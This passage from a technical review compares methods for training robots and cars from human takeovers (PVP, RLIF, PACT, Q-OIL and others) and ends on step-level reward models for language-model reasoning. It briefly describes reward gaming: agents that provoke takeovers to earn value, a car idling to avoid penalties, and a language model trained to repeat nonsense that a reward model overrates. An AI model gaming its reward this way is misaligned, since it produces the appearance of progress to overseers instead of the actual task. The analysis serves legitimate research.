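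Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, describe the same problem for robots that receive a bonus for takeover steps. They warn that with a single critic, the bonus would spread backward, "reinforcing the actions that triggered the intervention". They train two critics instead. One learns only from the task's reward. The other adds the bonus but takes its estimate of the next state's value from the first, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. This fix needs a task reward. Without one, the first critic would have nothing to learn from, and blocking the bonus from spreading would also block the useful spreading that PVP depends on.

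As an agent improves, takeovers become rare, so the expert's steps make up a shrinking share of the recorded data. Some agents kept forgetting how to accelerate at the start of an episode, although the expert had shown them several times, because each demonstration lasted only a moment. PVP stores takeover steps and the agent's own steps in separate buffers and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. If the expert had driven 5% of the steps, a batch of 100 would contain 50 expert steps instead of about 5.

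### What each part of PVP contributes

PVP's success rate in MetaDrive was 85.7%, and 22.0% without bootstrapping. With the simulator's reward added, the success rate was 75.5%, although that agent crashed less often in training (30 times, compared with an average of 77 for PVP alone).

Peng and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method in CARLA, where each agent trained for 24,000 steps:

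| Version | Steps driven by the expert | Test success |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 73% |
| Simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 47% |
| No balanced buffers | 2,800 | 33% |
| No use of the agent's own steps | 4,200 | 33% |
| Ordinal loss in place of the labels | 8,000 | 27% |
| Random variation in the agent's actions | 12,300 | 20% |
| HACO, for comparison | 4,800 | 40% |

The comparison between labels and the ordinal loss is the most relevant to the problem of scale. With the ordinal loss, the proxy values grew much larger than with labels, and good actions became hard to tell from bad ones. Random variation, which had tired the trainers, did the most damage, even though the agent that used it received nearly twice as much help as PVP.

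It is harder to tell why the reward performed poorly. Peng and colleagues suggest that it may not match what people want from a driver. Another possible reason is that the reward and the labels are on different scales. The rewards in a successful MetaDrive episode add up to about 350, so the true value of a good action can be far above 1, and the label would then pull the estimate down. This would fit the adapted version's poor results in Atari games, which Jiang and colleagues attributed to the fixed values.

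Most of these versions ran only once, and they differed in how much the expert drove. The version without balanced buffers had less than half as much expert driving as PVP, so having fewer labels may explain some of its deficit. The differences are large enough that most of the parts probably help, but not large enough to rank them.

### How well do the results hold up?

Peng and colleagues retrained HACO for their comparison, with three control devices and 40,000 steps each time:

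| Control device | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Keyboard | 13.9% | 85.7% |
| Gamepad | 0% | 92.0% |

In the original experiments, also with a steering wheel, HACO had reached 83% after 30,000 steps. Peng and colleagues attribute the differences between devices to how people use them. With a gamepad, people tend to push the stick as far as it will go, and HACO, whose values have no upper limit, learns these extreme actions too strongly. This can explain the 0% with the gamepad, but not the fall from 83% to 35.5% with a wheel.

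Different settings may explain part of that fall. The original HACO gave the ordinal loss a weight of 10 and used batches of 1,024 steps, while the MetaDrive reruns used a weight of 1, batches of 128 steps and a learning rate three times as high. Different supervisors may also have contributed. HACO's 83% seems to depend on details that another experiment can easily get wrong, and its comparison with PVP is less clear-cut than it looks in the table.

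PVP's figures have weaknesses. The study recruited five students, all with driving licences and video game experience. Peng and colleagues also tested the agent at many points during training and reported the best result of each run. Luck inflates that result, just as random error inflates the highest of several value estimates. If an agent's true success rate stays at 80% and each test has 50 episodes, the best of ten tests will average about 89%. They did this for every method, so the ranking should be less distorted than the percentages.

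The supervisors' ratings agree with the ranking. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave PVP 4.8 and HACO 3.0 for complying with their intentions, and 4.7 and 2.3 for freedom from stress. There is good evidence that a person can train a simulated car this way in about an hour, since PVP worked with all three devices and in several simulators, including the video game Grand Theft Auto V. How often such a car would succeed with a new supervisor is much less certain.

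### A bound on violations during training

Peng and colleagues also proved a limit on how often the shared car acts against the expert's intentions. It uses three quantities:

- κ is the probability, per step, that the agent's action is undesired and the expert fails to take over.
- ε is the probability that the expert's own action is undesired.
- ψ is the share of steps on which the expert is in control.

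An undesired action can reach the road in only two ways. Either the expert misses a mistake by the agent, with probability at most κ, or the expert is driving and makes a mistake, with probability at most εψ. The expected number of violations at step t, discounted to the start, is therefore at most γᵗ(κ + εψ). Adding this up over all steps gives

discounted violations ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

For example, suppose the agent proposes an undesired action on 20% of steps and the expert catches 95% of these, so κ is 0.01. If the expert drives 30% of the time and errs on 2% of steps, the bound at a discount factor of 0.99 is (0.01 + 0.006) / 0.01 = 1.6.

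The product εψ is valid if ε limits the expert's error rate in every state. Peng and colleagues define ε as an average over states, but experts take over in the most difficult ones, where they probably make more mistakes than usual. With an average, all of the expert's errors could fall within takeovers, so the safe bound is (κ + ε) / (1 − γ), or 3 in the example. The proof for HACO did assume a limit in every state, and its bound has an additional term that grows with the range of actions the expert tolerates.

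Neither bound applies when the agent drives alone, because nobody stops the 20% of its actions that are undesired. Even if the agent met the same states as before, the discounted number of violations would be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. It will probably also meet worse states, since nobody corrects its course after a mistake. In the extreme case of the agent that drove at the boundary to provoke takeovers, an attentive expert could keep κ close to zero and the bound very low, yet the agent failed every test on its own. The bound describes how safe it is to supervise the agent, which is useful to know before someone does so in a car.

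### PVP4Real: adding imitation, and trying it on robots

PVP's actor learns only by raising the proxy value, so it can drift towards any action with a high value, including one the expert would never take. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added behavioural cloning to the actor's training. Their method, PVP4Real, minimises

− Q(s, a) − I · log π(a_h | s)

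where a is the action that the policy now chooses. The second term makes the expert's action more likely in the states where the expert took over. The value function learns from the same labels and bootstrapping as before.

They trained two real robots from scratch, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled delivery robot. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes. The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor using only camera and depth images. In 20 trials of each subtask, it compared as follows with a robot that cloned about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations:

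| Subtask | PVP4Real | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Emergency stop | 100% | 60% |

Both robots also learned to follow a person. The Go2 succeeded in every trial, even when the person turned sharply away at the start, which had never happened in training. The cloned policy failed all of those trials. Once it lost sight of the person, it had no demonstrations of what to do next.

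These results show that learning from takeovers can work outside a simulator, where cameras are noisy and commands arrive late. They don't show how much the imitation term helped, because PVP was not tested without it on the real robots. PVP4Real was compared with PVP only in MetaDrive, with a trained program as the expert and eight runs per method, and it needed less expert intervention. The imitation term also doesn't remove the incentive to provoke a takeover, because it acts only in states where the expert is already in control.

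*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) replaces each single value with a distribution of possible values, so the system can also estimate the policy's confidence. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot decides when to hand control to the person, so the person no longer has to watch constantly for mistakes.

### Predictive Preference Learning: copying a correction into the near future

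When an expert takes over early, the agent doesn't reach the dangerous states ahead, so it gets no corrections for them, though it may well reach them when it drives alone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses forecasts to make up for the missing corrections.

Once a second, the system predicts where the car will go if the agent repeats its current action for the next ten steps. The expert sees the predicted path as a row of dots on the screen and takes over if the path leads to a crash. The system assumes that the expert's action would also be better than the agent's in the first L predicted states. With L set to 4, each takeover step produces five comparisons: one for the current state and four for predicted states the car never reached.

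The policy learns from these comparisons directly, by minimising

− log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) )

Here s̃ is the current or a predicted state, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The last part of the method is a cloning loss on the expert's real actions.

The copied corrections become less reliable further ahead. Steering left may be right now and still right 0.4 seconds later, but after a full second the car could be past the obstacle and heading for the opposite kerb. Cai and colleagues proved a bound on how much return the agent loses compared with the expert. With constants left out, it has the form

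√(training error + label error) + state mismatch

The label error measures how much the copied actions differ from what the expert would do. The state mismatch measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits when acting alone. A larger L should reduce the mismatch but increase the label error, so an intermediate value should work best. In MetaDrive, L = 4 worked best.

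After 10,000 steps with human experts, agents trained with Predictive Preference Learning succeeded in 76% of test episodes, compared with 46% for PVP and 11% for HACO. The experts drove for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 with PVP. When a trained program was the expert, Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% and HACO 36% after 10,000. The program used the same forecast-based rule for taking over with every method, so the advantage in that test can't come just from seeing danger earlier.

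Both parts of the training were necessary. In further tests with the program as expert, the full method scored 81%, the cloning loss alone 42% and the comparisons alone 4%. The forecasts didn't have to be perfect. With a simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary, the method scored 78%, nearly as high as with the simulator itself.

Predictive Preference Learning has no value function and no bootstrapping, so a rescue has no value that could spread back to the mistake before it, and the agent gains nothing by provoking a rescue. However, a correction applies only to the states in the forecast, which extends less than half a second ahead in MetaDrive, while PVP can in principle pass a label back over any number of steps.

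The human tests had five participants and took place only in simulation. The method also assumes that the expert always demonstrates the best action. If an expert reacts too late or chooses badly, the system copies the mistake into the next four states as well.

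## Judging the actions around a takeover (from 2023)

The cars in the previous section had no score to learn from, but a robot arm plugging in a cable can have one, because a camera can check whether the plug is in the socket. Suppose the arm knocks the plug sideways, and the expert takes over, straightens it and pushes it in. The episode is scored as a success, so the learning algorithm has to determine how much credit to give the agent's mistake.

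### Credit for a rescued mistake

Suppose success brings a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the mistake came ten steps before the end. The recorded return from the mistake is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, although the agent alone would have failed and earned 0. If a slower action in the same state would have let the agent succeed by itself in 15 steps, its return would be 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46, so an agent that chooses actions by their recorded returns would choose the mistake.

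Bootstrapping leads to a similar result less directly. The target for the agent's last step before the takeover uses the value of the agent's own next action, which the expert replaced. The robot never carried out that action, so its value is a guess. In the training data, the expert succeeds from the same state, and a network tends to give similar actions similar values, so the guess can easily be too high. The agent's mistake then gets part of the credit for the expert's success. Once the agent has learned to straighten the plug itself, though, 0.60 is about right, because it no longer needs the rescue.

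*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that treats a takeover as more data and doesn't try to separate the agent's mistake from the expert's correction. A classifier trained for each task gives a positive reward on success and nothing otherwise. Half of each training batch comes from a store of 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other half from data collected during training. The critic learns by ordinary bootstrapping, so the agent doesn't have to copy the expert and can learn better actions than the expert's.

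HIL-SERL learned to assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, it succeeded almost every time on nearly all tasks. Its success rate was on average about twice that of imitation from the same amount of human data, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. So a robot can learn well without any special treatment of takeovers. HIL-SERL is the baseline for most of the later methods.

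### RLIF: the takeover as a punishment

A year earlier, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used no success reward. Its agent receives −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from these rewards. Because success earns nothing, a rescue can't pass any credit back to the mistake. If the mistake came four steps before the punished one, bootstrapping gives it a value of about −0.95⁴ = −0.81.

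RLIF builds on the idea that people can often spot a mistake that they can't correct well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to stay out of such situations, rather than to brake hard. RLIF therefore relies on when the expert takes over and doesn't assume that the expert then acts well.

It does need the timing to carry information. Luo and colleagues assume that the expert takes over with probability β whenever

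Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref is the value function by which the expert judges actions, which may be much better than the expert's own skill. The threshold δ is how large a shortfall the expert tolerates, and β must be above one half (it was about 0.95 in the experiments).

Their analysis bounds the regret, meaning how much return the learned policy loses compared with the best one. They set it against the bound for DAgger, a method in which an expert supplies the right action for states the agent visits and the agent imitates it:

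RLIF: regret ≤ min( V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp ) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: regret ≤ ( V* − V_exp ) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V*, V_ref and V_exp are the values of the best policy, the policy behind the expert's judgment and the expert's own policy. ε measures how often the learned policy's action differs from theirs. The last term, δε / (1 − γ), bounds the discounted sum of per-step losses. A policy that avoids takeovers never picks an action more than δ worse than the reference action, so it loses at most δε per step on average.

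With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is 5. If the three values are 100, 95 and 88, the bound is 10 for RLIF and 17 for DAgger. The two bounds can differ by at most 10, because the proof assumes that neither the expert nor the reference policy would provoke takeovers, and it puts the learned policy within 5 of both. The theorem doesn't cover an expert who judges well but acts badly, the case for which RLIF seems most useful.

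The experiments do cover that case. In simulation, trained programs of varying quality played the expert. These are the results with the weakest expert on each task, on a scale where a good policy scores about 100:

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
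| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, stayed close to the level of its weak experts. But these experts were weak only at acting, since they used an accurate value function to decide when to take over. When the researchers replaced it with one trained on data from a policy that scored 10, the walking robot's score fell from 103 to 34. The agents also started from recordings of expert behaviour. Cloning those recordings alone gave the hopping robot a score of 65, which may explain why random takeovers did so little harm in that task.

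With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials.

An agent can also avoid punishment by doing nothing if the expert steps in only to prevent damage. A constant penalty for takeovers had kept one of HACO's cars at its starting point. RLIF needs an expert who also takes over when the robot is too slow.

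### PACT: finding the faulty segment

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, kept HIL-SERL's success reward and tried to remove the undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, first locates the mistake. It trains a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is, assuming that each demonstration progresses evenly from 0 to 1. After a rescued episode, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The faulty segment runs from that point until estimated progress begins to rise for three steps in a row, or until the takeover if it never does.

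How much credit to remove depends on the moment of takeover. The expert preferred one action to another, so the critic should value the expert's action more highly. PACT measures by how much it fails to do so:

A = max( Q(s_h, agent's action) − Q(s_h, expert's action), 0 )

where s_h is the state in which the expert took over. Each step t in the faulty segment then gets a lower training target:

corrected target = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − ω(t) A

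The weight ω(t) rises from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at its end, because later steps are more closely tied to the takeover.

Suppose the critic values the agent's action at 0.70 and the expert's at 0.55, so A is 0.15. A target of 0.60 falls to 0.45 at the end of the segment, but only to 0.59 at the start. If the original mistake is at the start, most of its correction has to come through bootstrapping from the lowered values after it. If the critic already ranks the expert's action higher, A is 0 and nothing changes, even if both values are far too high. PACT corrects a wrong ranking but doesn't estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

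The actor also receives a direct signal that pulls it towards the expert's action and pushes it away from its own replaced action. On five tasks with a real arm, PACT compared with HIL-SERL as follows:

| Task | HIL-SERL success | PACT success |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% |
| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% |
| Picking out a banana | 67% | 95% |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | 55% | 70% |
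| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% |

The expert controlled 32.3% of steps instead of 47.1%, and average training time fell from 81 minutes to 63. In the block task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the direct signal to the actor, and 60% without the critic's correction. The correction seems to matter more than the direct signal, although this test covers only one task.

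It is harder to say whether the corrected values are right. Liu and colleagues compared them with the recorded returns of rescued episodes. By this measure, HIL-SERL's values in the faulty segments were 0.02 to 0.11 too high and PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 too low. But those returns include the expert's help. The agent's own return would probably have been lower, so some of PACT's apparent underestimate may be justified. The progress network is a weakness in tasks where the robot has to back off before continuing, because a necessary retreat can look like a mistake.

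### ReF-HIL: a floor and a fence

PACT makes the critic compare two actions, but the values of both can be too high or too low. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from RLIF's) adds a separate estimate of the value of the expert's way of doing the task. This estimate is learned from demonstrations and from takeovers in which the expert went on to succeed. Only the expert's part of such an episode counts as successful experience, so the agent's earlier mistake gets no credit for the success.

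This estimate sets a floor for the main critic. For every state in the successful data, ReF-HIL has a reference action learned from the expert's behaviour. If the estimate for that action is 0.8 and the main critic gives it 0.5, training raises the critic's value. If the critic gives it 0.9, the floor has no effect, so experience can still show that the action is better than the expert data suggest.

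Up to ten of the agent's actions before each takeover must rank below the reference action, by an average margin of one step's penalty. Experts can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which trains both value estimates toward the return of an episode that never succeeds.

The fence limits where the actor may look for better actions. A network scores how close an action is to what the expert has done in similar states, and an action is inside the fence if its score is at least 90% of the reference action's score. The actor follows the critic's value estimates for actions inside the fence. For an action outside it, the value is the reference value minus a penalty that grows with distance, which keeps the actor from choosing something the expert never tried just because the critic overestimates its value.

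ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of test episodes on five tasks with a real robot arm, and reached 90% success in training after 18 to 63 minutes. The hardest task was to route two branches of a cable into their slots in order, with a reward only at the end. ReF-HIL succeeded in 95% of episodes on this task, compared with 46.7% without the floor and the other value corrections, and about 77% without the fence.

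On a gear-assembly task, however, removing the fence raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the time needed. Luo and colleagues suggest that when a task needs only small adjustments, a fence built from inconsistent corrections may restrict the agent without helping it. They also tried adding an imitation penalty inside the fence. After about 70 minutes on the cable task, that version had reached 45% success and the normal one 90%, based on one training run each.

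### What people do when they take over

RLIF relies on the expert's timing, while PACT and ReF-HIL rely mostly on the expert's actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked both. Eight people with experience of remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control. To judge the transitions, they trained a strong policy and value function for each task.

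Compared with the best action available, the agent's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People instead took over after the value of the state had stopped rising or had begun to fall. This contradicts RLIF's model, in which the expert reacts to a single bad action. The punishment will therefore often fall on an ordinary step at the end of a stall, and bootstrapping has to carry it back to whatever caused the stall. But if people react to stalls, an agent can't escape punishment by standing still.

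The researchers built a simulated supervisor that takes over when progress stalls. On held-out data, it predicted 61% of human takeovers, compared with 45% for a model that reacts to single bad actions. Only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted were real, which leaves much of people's timing unexplained.

The corrections were often poor. A typical corrective action left the robot with about 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for the demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal. The person's action was better than the one it replaced in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A method that treats every takeover as proof that the expert's action was better would therefore produce many wrong labels.

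The participants' corrections also differed from what the agents finally learned, for example by grasping an object from the other side. The agent's final action had at least as high a value as the human's action in the same state. This comparison may exaggerate the faults in the corrections, because the value function used to score them came from a trained policy with its own way of doing the task. A sensible first move toward a left-side grasp can score badly if that policy always grasps from the right. The participants also worked through a simulated camera view and a 3D mouse, which makes it harder to give good corrections.

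### Q-OIL: a bonus that can't leak back

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a correction is best used as a hint about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, keeps the success reward and adds a bonus b to every step under the expert's control. The previous section described the danger of such a bonus and their remedy of two critics. The targets are:

task critic: r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

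The actor follows the optimistic critic, with a weak pull towards imitating the corrections.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. With a single critic, the action that provoked the takeover gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the first bonus alone. If the expert stays in control for ten steps and earns the bonus on each, the gain can reach 2.93, nearly three times the reward for success. Using two critics reduces the gain to 0.

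Even with two critics, mistakes that the expert rescues still get credit. The task critic learns from episodes that the expert saved, so the reward for success can pass back through it to the earlier mistake, as in HIL-SERL. In the plug example, the mistake could still be worth 0.60.

As the agent improves, takeovers make up a smaller share of the data and the bonus has less influence. The researchers tested bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 on three simulated tasks with their simulated supervisor. Success hardly changed over that range when the agent had two critics, but it fell as the bonus grew when the agent had only one. On a simple grid, the agent with one critic got stuck because inflated values had spread to every cell it had visited.

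On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the methods it was tested against, with almost 30% less human effort. The team also used it to improve a two-armed robot that already had a pretrained policy. The comparison method there was the same as Q-OIL without the bonus, so the difference shows what the bonus adds:

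| Task | Success without bonus | Success with bonus | Steps under human control, without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% and 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% and 10.7% |

These figures come from 30 test episodes for the bottle and only 10 for the coffee beans, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

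### Punishment, bonus or comparison?

The methods disagree less than they seem to, because they put their marks on different steps:

| Method | What a takeover changes | What has to be true of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Nothing; the expert's steps join the data | Some corrections lead to success |
| RLIF | The agent's last step before it earns −1 | Takes over at the right times |
| PVP | The expert's action gets +1 and the replaced one −1 | Acts better than the agent |
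| PACT | Values in the faulty segment fall | Acts better than the agent |
| ReF-HIL | Up to ten earlier actions rank below the reference | Succeeds, and acts better than the agent did before the takeover |
| Q-OIL | The expert's steps earn a bonus | Leads the robot somewhere useful |

A designer could in principle punish the step before a takeover, compare the two actions at the takeover, and give a bonus for the steps after it. The main dispute is over how far to trust when a person takes over and what they do, and the human study gives reasons to doubt both.

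The most direct test of the dispute also comes from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. The methods had 8,000 steps to learn the first task and 12,000 to learn the second. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger learned something, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in that many steps. So a bonus worked better than a punishment when training was short and the corrections were imperfect. In a separate test with simulated experts who always succeeded, most methods reached high success rates and plain imitation was competitive.

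The available evidence shows little difference between punishment and comparison. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan had students new to the MetaDrive simulator train cars with RLIF and PVP, and added random delays to the controls. After 20,000 steps, the cars trained with RLIF reached their destination in 19% of test episodes and those trained with PVP in 17%. PVP's success rate was 85.7% in its own study, which used twice as many steps and no such delays.

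PACT and ReF-HIL both did much better than HIL-SERL, but neither study included RLIF or Q-OIL. HIL-SERL's results also vary widely between studies. It averaged 58% success in the PACT experiments and about 5% in the ReF-HIL experiments, although its designers had reported success on nearly every attempt. The tasks, robots and training times differed, and each team ran the competing methods itself. These results suggest that using takeovers for more than replay data saves training time. It is still unclear which use is best, and the answer probably depends on how good the expert's corrections are.

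### Letting a learned value call for the takeover

All of these methods require a person to watch the robot constantly. Xue and colleagues gave that job to a second agent, which learns when to ask for help. Their system, AGSA, estimates one value for giving the human control and another for leaving the agent in control, and chooses the option with the higher value. When the person is given control, they drive for a few steps, then say whether it was a good moment to ask and whether this stretch of driving went better than the last one. Their answers train the values AGSA uses to decide when to ask again.

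AGSA's driving agent learns as in RLIF, with a reward of −1 for the step before each handover and 0 otherwise. It doesn't learn from the person's driving, so clumsy driving can't mislead it directly. In the test with students, AGSA's cars reached their destination in 40% of episodes, about twice as often as with RLIF or PVP, and people had to pay attention for 7,900 of the 20,000 steps. On a 5-point scale of the concentration required, they rated AGSA 1.6 and RLIF 4.7.

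Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, went further and let a program carry out most of the rescues too. They first train a proxy value function on recordings of successes and failures and then freeze it. During training, a second network follows the robot's estimated value V and computes a risk from the last few steps:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γ_rⁱ ( expected progress − actual progress i steps ago )

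where γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose V is 0.4, expected progress is 0.02 per step, the window covers five steps and γ_r is 0.9. If V has been rising by 0.02 each step, the risk is 0. If it has been flat, the risk is 0.6 × 0.082 = 0.049. When the risk passes a threshold, the program looks up a similar past failure, finds a good state that the robot later reached in that episode, and steers towards it. Like the people in the Q-OIL study, the program reacts to a stall and ignores a single poor action.

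Adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm raised average success from 81% to 88% and reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The gain in success could partly be chance, since each task had 20 test episodes, but the reduction in human control was large and appeared in every task.

If the value that triggers the override is wrong, the error enters the agent's training. For example, a robot may be pushing on a memory module that sits crooked in its slot. If the value keeps rising because the module looks almost seated, the risk stays at 0 and the robot gets no help. If the robot correctly pulls back to try again and the value falls, the program may interrupt a good move. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated value can trigger recovery too early or too late.

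Their labels for the recordings could cause such errors. They label progress as rising evenly from 0 to 1 in a successful episode and as 0 throughout a failed one. If the successes include rescued episodes, the mistakes in those episodes are labeled as steady progress. The function meant to detect mistakes then once again gives credit for the rescued ones.

In AGSA, every false alarm punishes a good step and every missed danger leaves a bad one unpunished. Xue and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by replacing their learned trigger with two cruder ones, without changing how the driving agent learned. One predicted failures from past interventions, and the other requested help when the system was uncertain. On the two-legged walking robot, the average score fell from 118 to 6 with the failure predictor and to 18 with the uncertainty trigger. On the easier hopping robot, it fell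 only from 94 to 90 and 81, respectively.

Their theory points the same way. It guarantees that the learned policy's return is at least the human's return minus

4 ε_r / (1 − γ)²

where ε_r is the largest error in the reward model learned from people's comparisons. At a discount factor of 0.99, this multiplies the error by 40,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so an error of 0.0025 in a single state is enough to make the guarantee empty.

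### Corrections in a large robot model

The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses takeovers on a much larger scale. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its training begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The robot then practises a task, experts sometimes take over to correct it, and a person labels each episode a success or a failure.

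All of this data trains a value function that predicts how much time remains until success, on a scale from −1 to 0. It learns from recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping. The system uses it to estimate the advantage of actions in the data, then marks each action as an improvement or not. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, with the mark as an extra input. To get better behaviour, the operator gives the trained policy the positive mark as input. The method doesn't train an actor to maximise a critic's estimates, so an inflated value for an action nobody tried is less likely to mislead the policy.

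Rescues can still distort the marks. Suppose a state has a value of −0.20, and the next few steps use up 0.05 of the available time. If the robot makes normal progress, the new value is −0.15 and the advantage is −0.05 − 0.15 + 0.20 = 0. If it makes a mistake that lowers the value to −0.35, the advantage is −0.20, which clearly indicates a problem. But if experts nearly always repair that mistake quickly, the new state's value, estimated from recorded outcomes, may be −0.20. The advantage is then only −0.05, and the mistake is hard to tell from slightly slow progress.

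The gains were large despite these distortions. On some of the hardest tasks, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The robots learned from demonstrations, practice and corrections together, so these results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

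## Expert labels on the reasoning steps of language models (from 2022)

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing several reasoning steps and then an answer. The answer doesn't reliably show which steps are correct, because two errors can cancel out and one error can make the answer wrong even if every other step is right. A process reward model is a second language model that scores each step separately. It learns to predict the marks that experts gave to the steps in a limited number of solutions, and can then score every step of any solution. The state is the problem plus the steps already written, and the action is the next step.

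### The first step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected step labels for a model's solutions to grade-school math problems. Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so 1,560 marked solutions produced 9,856 step labels. To make the most of their budget, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

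At test time the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the reward model helped to choose one.

| Method of choosing | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The step labels added little beyond the final-answer labels, even though the second reward model started from the weights of the first and so had the benefit of both. The annotators also disagreed too often for the difference in faulty reasoning to mean much.

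In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a far larger collection with 800,000 step labels. Their reward model solved 78% of a representative sample of problems from MATH, a much harder set, and step labels clearly did better there than labels on final answers.

Choosing among finished solutions rarely exploits a reward model's errors, because the choice is limited to what the language model would have written anyway. Suppose one solution in a million is nonsense that the reward model rates as perfect. With 96 solutions per problem, such nonsense appears in about one problem in 10,000. Using the same scores as a reward in training makes the language model more likely to repeat any nonsense that scores highly.

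Uesato and colleagues also trained a language model with their step scores, and nothing went wrong. The reward model picked the best of 96 candidates for each next line, and the language model learned to imitate the picks. But the training treated each line as a separate episode and never added up the scores, so writing more lines earned no extra reward.

### What a step score can mean

A score of 0.8 might mean that the step is probably correct. It might also be a value, the probability that the model will reach the right answer from here. Or it might measure how much the step raised that probability, which is an advantage, the meaning that COACH gives to a trainer's praise. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and writes these four lines:

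| Line | Correct so far? | Value after the line | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a slip in arithmetic | No | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Notices the slip and corrects it | No | 0.9 | +0.7 |

The last of the four lines is the most useful, but it counts as incorrect under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues because it comes after a mistake.

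Values have the practical advantage that nobody has to read the steps. A program has a model finish the solution several times from each step and checks the answers against a key. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled a step correct if any of eight such attempts succeeded, which is a generous test. After the slip in the table, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so the slip would get the label "correct" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83.

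### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step score should be an advantage. They train the language model with

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the model in training, and Q^π is its chance of reaching the right answer after the step. A^μ is the progress that the step makes for another policy, the prover μ, measured as the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. The coefficient α sets the weight of A^μ.

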